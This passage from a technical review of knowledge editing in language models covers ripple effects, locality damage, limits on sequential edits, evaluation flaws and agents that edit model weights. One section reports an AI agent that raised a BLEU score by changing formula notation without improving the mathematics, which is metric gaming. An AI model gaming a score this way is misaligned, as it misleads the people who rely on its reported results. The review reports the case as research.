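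The results are good on Qwen3, with 99.3% success, 94.1% generalisation and a locality score of 81.0, compared with 84.5 before editing. On GPT-OSS-20B, generalisation was only 44.1%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The router does not limit the edit's scope in either case. Gu and colleagues treat routing as something else an edit can damage and use the projection to protect it.

### Code for the added parts

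An overwritten matrix has the same shape as the old one, so existing software can run it. Added components often need new code. SERAC requires a program that stores the edits, runs the classifier and chooses between two models, but it needs no access to the original model's weights, and Mitchell and colleagues could use the same trained editor with several T5 models. GRACE adds a search to one layer, which made a small model take 1.32 times as long to answer. *ALOE* keeps its gates inside an MLP block and needs no separate retriever, but software written for the original model computes only $Wh$ and would have to be changed to compute the gates.

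Anyone who can change that code can use GRACE, then inspect and delete its entries one by one. Deleting an entry restores the old behaviour exactly, whereas undoing a weight edit requires a record of the original weights.

Transformer-Patcher comes closest to an edit in place, since its additions are ordinary neurons. But they make one block wider than the others, so anyone using software that expects equal widths would have to change the software or pad the other blocks with neurons whose weights are all zero. The model also grows with more edits, and a question-answering model with 139 million weights was 4.5% larger after 2,308 of them. Huang and colleagues suggest using the added neurons for quick corrections, then fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.

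## Side effects of one edit and of many

A patch stays local only if the patcher knows what enters and leaves the patched code and the rest of the program keeps its meaning. For a small function, the patcher can list the inputs and outputs, as the VIBES file does by naming the registers that new code must leave alone. Nobody can write such a list for an edited weight matrix, because its output goes into the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Editors have to test the model to find out what else has changed.

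### Changes that should follow from an edit

An edit needs some side effects and must avoid others, even among facts about the same subject. If a country moves its capital and an editor updates the model, the model's answer about where the government sits should change too, but its answers about the country's currency and language should stay the same.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called the required changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. It asks six kinds of question about each edit. For an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, they are:

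| Test | Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition with the new answer | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Composition with another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Aliases | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Nicholas? | No |
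| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues used only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly. Even so, average accuracy with ROME, MEMIT and an older method was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Accuracy on alias questions was at least 86.8% in every setting. But after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of the relation specificity questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly before. This is consistent with how ROME works, since its key identifies the subject and not the question.

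When an edit failed to carry over to a related fact, it usually still disrupted the model's old answer. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on the first LLaMA model, it gave the old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and produced something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences from the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain ROME's results. A patcher who corrects only one copy of a duplicated function leaves a similar fault. The patcher can search the file for the other copies, but a model editor has no comparable way to list everything that depends on a fact.

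Researchers still use these tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores edits on the same criteria, with the two kinds of composition merged. In August 2026, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* reported RippleEdits results for Qwen2.5-7B in which prompting still outperformed weight-based methods, despite three years of improvements to editing. Looking up the stored edit and adding it to the prompt scored 0.438, while AlphaEdit scored 0.168, ROME 0.145, and WISE, which keeps its edits in additional weights, 0.142.

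Writing such questions by hand is slow. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate them from rules that a program extracts from a database of facts. One rule is that spouses share a nationality, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should also change her husband's. This is only a tendency, and a model that kept the husband British could well be right. The results are also hard to interpret, because scores can be low even on the edited facts themselves. With ROME on a small GPT-2 model, the score for overlap with the expected words was 16.4 out of 100 on those facts and 8.7 on the derived questions.

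### Damage further away

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues point out that it would not show whether editing France's capital had also changed the model's answer about Poland's population.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked 432,562 facts into a graph in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They then taught false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, to four open models with between 2 and 31 billion weights. Afterwards they repeated questions that the models had previously answered correctly about facts up to five steps from an updated one. Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a connected one, roughly 36% of the answers had become wrong.

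This figure doesn't apply to rank-one edits, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 150 question-answer pairs per false fact. It may also overstate the damage. A few nearby answers should change if Lyon is the capital, and an answer counts as wrong unless it exactly matches an accepted name, so a change in phrasing could lower the score.

In all four models, facts were more likely to go wrong if their answer was a popular entity, meaning one that is also the answer to many other questions. Confusion between similar names explains little of the damage. Entities with nearly identical names had a higher error rate, 63.5%, but they made up less than 1% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by having the model keep its original behaviour on a small set of popular facts during the update.

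### Probability that moves among the other answers

Raising one answer's probability must lower the probability of others. Jeong, Kim and Kang argued in *KLOD* (August 2026) that how this decrease is distributed causes much of the damage from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. Cross-entropy takes no account of how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a model can place the Space Needle in one of three cities, and two different edits both raise "Paris" to 0.85:

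| Answer | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seattle | 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.01 |
| Portland | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.14 |

Both edits have a cross-entropy of 0.16, so training does not favor either. Edit A leaves Seattle about five times as likely as Portland, while Edit B makes Portland 14 times as likely as Seattle. The same weights also process questions about other things in Seattle, and shifting those answers from "Seattle" towards "Portland" could make them wrong.

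To measure the shift, Jeong and colleagues remove the target answer, rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compare the distribution before the edit, $q_0$, with the one after it, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v\neq \text{target}} q_0(v)\,\ln\frac{q_0(v)}{q(v)}$$

This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for edit A and about 1.86 for edit B. KLOD adds it to the training objective, along with a similar term that preserves the model's predictions at every earlier word of the prompt. KLOD also stops raising the target's probability once it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85.

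Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with each method. LocFT-BF fine-tunes the same single matrix as KLOD but uses ordinary cross-entropy, and UltraEdit is another recent weight editor:

| Method | KL among other answers, edited prompts | KL, unrelated prompts | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 8.97 | 10.14 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 5.60 | 4.81 | 59.4 | 15.8 |
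| UltraEdit | 4.65 | 4.52 | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| KLOD | 0.15 | 1.13 | 47.4 | 44.8 |

KLOD's low drift on edited prompts is expected, since training minimises it directly. Its drift on unrelated prompts is better evidence, because KLOD doesn't train on them. But drift can't fully explain differences in locality, since UltraEdit drifts slightly less than AlphaEdit on unrelated prompts and still has much lower locality.

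The most direct evidence comes from removing parts of the method. KLOD's locality falls from 44.8 to 9.2 without the term for the other answers, but only to 41.3 without the term for earlier words. Stopping at the threshold with neither term gives a locality of 2.0, hardly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

The mechanism matters less on zsRE, where either term alone gives a locality above 81 and the two together give 86.5. CounterFact edits use new answers that the model had given very low probability, so more probability has to move, and the term for other answers helped most where the new answer had been least likely. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 increases generalisation on CounterFact to 62.4 but cuts locality to 19.5, so KLOD allows the trade-off between the two to be adjusted but does not remove it.

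### Disturbance along weakly used directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look inside the network for the cause of the damage. A layer's internal vectors vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If they normally vary by about 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a shift of 0.1 is 1% of the normal variation along the first and ten times the normal variation along the second.

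To make this precise, Ren and colleagues collect the vectors from $n$ inputs, subtract their average, and compute the principal directions $u_k$ with their singular values $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the signal along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385, so the same shift produces a relative change 128 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Ren and colleagues measured real edits and found the largest values of $R_k$ in weak directions. A single edit often pushed many of these values above 1. If later edits shift the weights the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

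AlphaEdit deliberately uses weak directions of the keys that enter the matrix, where ordinary inputs have little effect. Ren and colleagues are concerned with the matrix's output instead.

It is less clear that this distortion causes the damage. Later layers may ignore a direction with almost no signal, in which case even a large relative change would do no harm. Ren and colleagues accept that a high $R_k$ indicates a risk but doesn't show that the model will fail. They also find that high values tend to accompany poor results. The correlation with success on the edited facts is −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. Judging by the significance levels, each figure rests on only nine measurements, and $R_k$ and editing success may both simply get worse as edits accumulate. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations they report is statistically significant.

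The extreme ratios may also partly reflect rounding error, because a 32-bit number is precise to only about one part in 17 million, and these ratios include a singular value 128 million times smaller than the largest. In the layers that Ren and colleagues list from 5 to 25, the vectors' effective number of dimensions is still 76% to 80% of the maximum, although they describe the vectors as collapsed into few dimensions. The figure drops to 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31, but these layers come much later than the ones ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

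Their experiments show serious damage whatever the cause. They edited a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, and compared AlphaEdit with SCR, which retrieves stored facts and leaves the weights unchanged:

| After a sequence of zsRE edits | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Use in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
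| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scores only 15.5 for locality in this test, and AlphaEdit cuts that score by about half. Reasoning can also cause an edited model to produce the right next word but then return to the old fact or invent an explanation for the new one, a problem that shorter answers don't reveal.

Ten edits with ROME lowered the model's scores on mathematics problems by an average of 2.7 points, and after 100 edits it had lost almost all its ability to solve them. Its scores were nearly unchanged after 100 edits with AlphaEdit. Given their own AlphaEdit results, Ren and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that parameter editing damages core abilities largely regardless of the algorithm.

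### The same hundred requests in three orders

Another experiment shows how unpredictably damage can build up. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents OVE, a method for stopping models from reproducing passages of their training text. OVE changes the output columns of a few neurons so that they no longer favour the next word of the passage.

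Ideally, the change to a column would lower that token's score and leave every other score alone. This is generally impossible, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions. OVE therefore computes the closest approximation. If the columns of $U$ are the vectors that the model uses to score each token, $u_s$ is the column for token $s$, and $\delta$ is the desired change in its score, then

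$$\Delta w = \delta\,(UU^\top)^{-1}u_s, \qquad \text{change achieved} = \delta\; u_s^\top (UU^\top)^{-1}u_s$$

The factor after $\delta$ in the second formula lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token, so the same procedure suppresses some words strongly and others hardly at all. OVE searches the passage for places where a small change should have a large effect.

Hakimi and colleagues first used OVE to edit OLMo-7B for one passage at a time, restoring the weights after each. OVE changed at most five columns per passage, and 24.5% of the 634 passages could still be recovered in at least one of 21 attempts. REVS, an earlier method, made about 376 changes per passage and left 32.0% recoverable. General test scores moved by less than 0.4 points with OVE, but those tests did not detect its effect on other contexts that called for the same words. In those contexts, OVE made 19.3% of previously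 correct predictions wrong, compared with 4.1% for REVS.

They then applied 100 requests in a row without restoring the weights, and repeated the experiment with the same requests in two other orders. The table gives the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 16.59 in the unedited model:

| Method | 50 requests, average | 100 requests, order 1 | 100 requests, order 2 | 100 requests, order 3 |
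|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, up to 5 changes per request | 1.30 | 1.51 | 107.65 | 49.47 |
| OVE, up to 20 changes per request | 3.21 | 8.14 | 747.42 | 9.94 |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 1.24 |

After 50 requests, OVE with five changes looked nearly as safe as REVS. After 100, the model was almost intact with one order of requests and badly damaged with the other two. With the second order, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 24.5 points.

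These differences arise because OVE chooses neurons and calculates each change using the model as earlier requests have left it, so a different order produces different edits. If the changes were fixed matrices, their sum would be the same in any order. Patches prepared in advance for an executable also produce the same file in any order, provided that none of them overlap.

The number of changes was also a poor guide to their total size. After 100 requests, OVE with five changes had moved the weights about four times as far from their original values as REVS, despite making far fewer changes. A good result halfway through a sequence did not guarantee a good one at the end, though Hakimi and colleagues tested only one model and three request orders, too few to show how often a sequence goes wrong.

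### A ceiling on the number of edits?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong (Guo, 2026), proposes a limit that holds for any editing method. The argument starts from the superposition hypothesis, under which a matrix stores $n$ features, each with its own key, in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is greater than 1. The keys therefore can't all be perpendicular, but Guo assumes that they nearly are, with any two overlapping by at most $c/\sqrt{d}$. For Llama 2 7B, with $d = 4{,}096$ and $c \approx 1.10$, this maximum is 1.7%.

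According to Guo's theorem, an edit that changes one feature's value from $v$ to $v'$ disturbs the other features by an average of at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert v'-v\rVert\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

If each edit has an average size $\eta$ and the model tolerates a total disturbance $\tau$, the number of edits it can take is

$$K^*=\frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\alpha = 2.1$, this gives about 13 edits for Llama 2 7B. Guo recommends retraining after that.

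The basic impossibility is sound, for the same reason that protecting two inputs blocked the edit in the two-dimensional example of the rank-one formula.

The square-root ceiling does not follow from it. The formula for $K^*$ multiplies the disturbance from one edit by the number of edits, as if they all pushed in the same direction. But the proof assumes that edits are independent and says that the variance of their combined effect grows in proportion to $K/d$. The typical disturbance then grows only with $\sqrt{K/d}$, and the limit becomes

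$$K\approx\frac{\tau^2 d}{c^2\eta^2(1-1/\alpha)}\approx 85$$

This limit is proportional to $d$ itself, so doubling the dimension would double the number of edits instead of raising it by 41%.

Guo's measurements fit the square root better than this corrected version. The observed limits for four models were 5, 6, 9 and 13 edits. The largest model is 5.3 times as wide as the smallest, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. However, four models is a small sample, and Guo chose the tolerance to match the point where the loss of other facts becomes measurable. Varying the tolerance between 0.05 and 0.15 moves the predicted limit from 6 to 19.

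The thesis also measured how many of 5,000 unrelated facts Llama 2 7B retained:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

ROME's decline is steady, with no sudden drop near 13 edits. For MEMIT, which edited three layers, the formula predicts a limit of about 38 edits, but retention falls below 90% soon after 15.

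### If the features are not nearly perpendicular

The result depends as much on the assumption that keys are nearly perpendicular as on the algebra. If related facts have keys that lie close together, an edit damages those facts more than Guo's average and other facts less. For example, editing a fact about one Seattle tower might shift a fact about another by 60% and a fact about chemistry by almost nothing. The limit would then depend on which facts someone edits, and many edits on one topic would be riskier than the same number spread over many topics.

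If groups of features occupy separate subspaces, edits in one group do not affect the others, and each group has its own limit. If a layer has no more features than dimensions, $\alpha$ is at most 1 and the theorem sets no limit. Guo leaves open what happens when features interact nonlinearly. For example, later layers might filter out small disturbances before they affect an answer.

Ordinary keys use some directions much less than others, which also gives editing methods a way to reduce the disturbance. MEMIT and AlphaEdit steer their changes towards the less-used directions, and this may be how some methods get so far past 13 edits. If keys filled every direction equally, ROME's matrix $C$ would be a multiple of the identity and would offer no way to reduce the disturbance.

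### Thousands of edits

The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit is the clearest counterexample to a limit of 13. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, it scored almost as well for locality as methods that leave the weights unchanged.

Other papers also report that models hold up on general tests after many edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) made all 20,877 CounterFact edits in sequence. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods, scores on a set of language tasks fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits, while the new method kept the model usable to the end, with a noticeable decline on one task. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and also tested knowledge, mathematics and programming. Its method preserved more of these abilities than ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different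 layers for different facts, gives individual examples of early and recent edits still working after 20,000 edits.

None of these results shows editing without damage. A model can stay fluent and keep its test scores while many individual facts change, as the single OVE edits showed. Measured damage also depends on which version of the model is used for comparison. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) defines locality by comparing the model with its state just before the latest batch of edits, not with the original. If each batch changed 0.1% of unrelated answers and none ever changed back, each comparison would show 99.9% of answers unchanged, but only about 37% of the original answers would remain after 1,000 batches.

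Jeong and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 150,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. KLOD still had a success rate of about 90%, but its locality had fallen from more than 85 at 3,000 edits to about 60, meaning that about two in five predictions that should have stayed the same had changed. Locality had dropped to about 30 for LocFT-BF and about 10 for UltraEdit. KLOD's locality fell this far even though it normally trains on all its edits together, in shuffled batches over several passes, which is easier than learning them one at a time.

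## Testing whether an edit did what was intended

You have to state what an edit should do before you can tell whether it succeeded or caused damage. For a patch, this statement can be short. Zucker's specification for one small function has two clauses, one for an address of zero and one for every other address, and a solver can search for an input that violates either one. No solver can do this for a whole language model, so people who edit models test them on samples of prompts and have to decide for themselves what the right answers are.

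### Why "change this fact" is not a specification

Suppose an editor wants a model to name Milan as the capital of Italy. This settles the answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" but leaves other prompts open:

- Where does Italy's parliament meet?
- What was the capital of Italy in 1990?
- Translate "Rome is the capital of Italy" into French.
- A student wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. Is that right?

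The last answer should change, and the second and third should not. Either result could be right for the first, since a parliament can stay where it is when a capital moves. A comparison with zero is enough to classify any address the function could receive, but each of these prompts has to be judged separately.

*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, traces the difficulty to how networks hold knowledge: a fact "is not stored; it is enacted". The model answers "Rome" because its computations on many different prompts all lead to that answer. There is no record to replace, so an edit changes the model's behaviour on a range of related inputs, and the editor has to specify that range.

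The essay distinguishes edits to one fact from edits to a whole relation, such as every country's capital. Changes to how a model organises its concepts, or to its persona or style of reasoning, are broader still. An edit meant to change one fact can have a broader effect. If the edit for Milan also made the model name Toronto as the capital of Canada, it would have altered the relation. The essay therefore argues that evaluations should cover these broader changes as well as factual accuracy. This is sensible, but the essay proposes no way to measure them, so an editor still has to turn "the model's worldview" into prompts with expected answers.

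Exact specifications do exist for some networks. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes the repair of a model that analyses jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers knew what the repaired model should predict and scored every edit against those predictions. Nobody has a full set of correct answers for everything a language model might be asked about Italy.

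### Letting the model answer unaided

The usual test can overstate an edit's success, even on the edited question itself. It uses teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct answer up to each point and checking only the next token. Suppose the expected answer is "Claudia Sheinbaum" and each name is one token. The test checks whether the model produces "Claudia", then supplies "Claudia" regardless of what the model produced and checks for "Sheinbaum". An unedited model that would have named someone else could well get the second token right and score 50%.

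Longer answers widen the gap. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of five tokens right when the earlier ones are correct, it scores 90% under teacher forcing. Its chance of producing the whole answer unaided is

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

The usual test also stops where the expected answer stops, so it misses a model that gives the new answer and then contradicts it.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this test with one in which the model generates its answers freely. Each edit started from the original Llama 2 7B chat model, so the results don't include damage from earlier edits. The table shows success on the edited questions for two datasets, zsRE and the paper's own QAEdit:

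| Method | zsRE, usual test | zsRE, unaided | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 92.9 | 55.2 |

The four methods look nearly equal on zsRE under the usual test, with fine-tuning first. When the model must answer unaided, fine-tuning drops to third and MEND succeeds less than a third of the time. Scores on reworded prompts also fall, with ROME's generalisation on QAEdit dropping from 74.4 to 41.1. The drop is smaller on CounterFact, where ROME's success goes from 99.6 to 83.6, probably because most answers there are a single word, so the usual test can supply little of the answer.

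### An AI agent edits a small model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. This is a much looser request than changing a particular fact. The agent could analyse the weights in Python and run Qwen up to 50 times on batches of practice problems or texts, but could not train it.

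When Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, notes that the agent's instructions mentioned this looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. The agent wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gave a direction $u$ in which the stream moves when the model loops. The agent then changed columns $w_j$ of the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19:

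$$w_j' = w_j-\alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

If $u$ is (1, 0) and a column is (3, 4), then $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 4), which no longer pushes the stream towards looping. With $\alpha = 6$, the column becomes (−15, 4) and pushes the stream strongly away from looping. The edit is rank-one within each layer because every changed column moves along $u$.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and changing every column in the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. The final version used $\alpha = 6$ on only the 64 columns per layer that contributed most to looping, and reached 55%. This changed 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024), or about 0.016% of the model.

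Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also rose from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, even though the agent had practised only on mathematics.

### What the agent's edit changed

After the edit, the share of correct answers on MATH-500 rose by 40.2 points. The share of answers that ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens fell by 59.9 points, from 93.0% to 33.1%, so finishing more often is enough to explain the whole gain. When the agent tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removed an obstacle and added no ability.

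Users could also have avoided the obstacle by leaving long reasoning switched off, which is the model's default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an article on a small news site, cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with this setting and the same token limit.

It is unclear how reliably an agent can find such an edit. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that each limit on model runs was tried only once, and that results did not improve steadily as the limit rose. With 25 runs instead of 50, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10 runs. Hu and colleagues later repeated the procedure on two Qwen models and found large differences between attempts, according to *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026).

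Koltcov and colleagues object that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with random edits of the same size, which leaves open the possibility that any change to those columns would have broken the loops. Barry found a partial check in the logs. The agent had tried a random direction on practice problems, and accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 9% for the unedited model and 55% for the final edit.

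Beating a random direction is easy, however, because a random direction in 1,024 dimensions barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. A harder comparison is with an ordinary method that needs no language model.

Barry saw that most of the agent's time had gone into choosing how far to move each column, and that this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Let $h_t$ be the activations of the block's neurons at token $t$. An edit that adds $v_j u$ to each column shifts the stream by $(v\cdot h_t)\,u$, so one can look for

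$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{with}\quad v\cdot h_t\le-\delta \text{ on looping tokens},\quad |v\cdot h_t|\le\varepsilon \text{ on productive ones}$$

The first condition pushes looping tokens at least $\delta$ away from the loop, and the second leaves productive tokens almost alone. Minimising the sum makes most $v_j$ zero. (No $v$ meets every condition in practice, so the program penalises violations.) Solving it takes a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for the agent's search:

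| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Agent's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, agent's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

The last row uses the model's own looping text instead of the agent's examples. This version scores a little lower on mathematics, which fits ZhiW's finding that the short invented texts give a better direction than real output. Both versions use the layers the agent chose.

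Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used a standard method to choose which weights to edit as well. Syed computed a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would help the model reproduce its own correct answers. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% after two to nine minutes of training. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%.

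Most of the weights that Syed's edits change are in the first three layers and multiply a nearly constant number. Changing such a weight adds nearly the same vector at every token, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as the edits. The edits therefore act almost regardless of the input, yet they help with the same fault as the agent's edit, which is 12 or more layers away.

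Which edit is better at mathematics depends on the token limit, which the goal "better at mathematics" doesn't specify. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scores 39.5% and the agent's edit scores 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, the agent's edit leads by 52.1% to about 45.6%. Adding Syed's edit at half strength to the agent's gives 62.2% with half as many tokens, so the two edits do not simply duplicate each other.

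### A higher score with the same mathematics

An edit may help a model finish a calculation it could already do, change the calculation itself, or change only how the answer looks. Koltcov and colleagues found a clear case of the last when they had an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for two tasks, with three independent attempts at each.

The first task was to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four symbols in an answer also occur in a reference answer. The reference answers use `C_{1}` for the first constant, while the model tended to write `C_1`. Both mean the same thing, but only one of the two adjacent symbol pairs in `C_1` also occurs in `C_{1}`. On practice problems, the unedited model solved 88% of the second-order equations but had a BLEU score of only 0.461.

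In every attempt, the agent worked out that the score depended on notation and edited the model to write formulas in the style of the references. The agent never saw the problems used for this test:

| Version | BLEU gain, second-order equations | BLEU gain, polynomial equations | Second-order equations solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 81% |
| Attempt 1 | 0.145 | 0.276 | 76% |
| Attempt 2 | 0.133 | 0.531 | 82% |
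| Attempt 3 | 0.110 | 0.534 | 83% |

The BLEU gains carried over to new problems, but the share of correct solutions did not rise. Random edits to the same layers changed BLEU by less than 0.01 on practice problems. When the prompt told the model which notation to use, the model did not follow the instruction and solved fewer equations. The edit passed these controls because it had a specific effect that neither random edits nor the prompt reproduced, but only a separate check of the mathematics showed what that effect was.

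Strengthening the first edit widened the gap between the two measures. At 1.5 times the edit's strength, BLEU on practice problems was 0.542, still above the original, but the model solved only 40% of the second-order equations.

### A higher score with better answers

The second task was to label Reddit comments with one of seven emotions. Koltcov and colleagues scored it with macro-F1. For each emotion, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of comments given this label that deserve it) with recall $R$ (the share of comments deserving it that get it), and macro-F1 is the average over the seven:

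$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that gives the same answer every time scores very low on macro-F1. With equal numbers of each of the seven emotions, a model that always answers "joy" has a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1 for joy. Its F1 is 0.25 for joy and zero for the other six, so its macro-F1 is 0.036.

The unedited model gave one of the seven labels only 39% of the time on the test set, and its most common answer was "sympathetic". But its internal states contained usable information about the emotion. In two attempts, the agent trained a linear classifier on these states and wrote it into the rows of the output matrix that score the seven labels. In the other attempt, it put a classifier into the last MLP block.

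| Version | Gave a valid label | Macro-F1, test set | Macro-F1, second held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39% | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Definitions of the emotions in the prompt | 46% | 0.135 | – |
| Edit that only forces a valid label | 100% | 0.101 | – |
| Edit with random directions | 97% | 0.103 | – |
| Agent, three attempts | 100% | 0.396–0.451 | 0.455–0.476 |
| Ridge regression, no agent | 99% | 0.424 | 0.464 |
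| Logistic regression, no agent | 83% | 0.363 | 0.380 |

The forced-label row rules out the explanation that the model had only learned to use the right words. With forced labels, the model gave a valid label every time but was no better at choosing the correct one.

The same kind of agent thus improved the answers in the emotion task but only their notation in the equation task, because it had different scores to raise. Most of the equations were already right, so the easiest way to raise BLEU was to change the notation. In the emotion task, macro-F1 could rise substantially only if the model picked the right label more often. In both cases the agent did what the score rewarded, so the choice of score was in effect the specification for the edit.

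Koltcov and colleagues matched the agent using ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, but they wrote its result into rows that one of the agent's attempts had chosen. They did not test whether a standard search would have found those rows. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a result with the same limitation. Salloum and Ali's optimiser repaired a language model better than GPT-6 Astra did, and in fewer runs, but they designed it from the agent's published logs. Syed's gradient method is better evidence that this kind of repair doesn't need an agent, because it picks its own weights.

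*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search rather than by understanding the network. This makes little difference to a user who only needs the loops to stop, but it matters if someone expects good behaviour on untested inputs because of the agent's explanation.

### Hidden or removed?

Some edits are meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers call this unlearning. If the model fails questions about the subject after the edit, the knowledge may be gone, or something may be stopping the model from reaching the answer.

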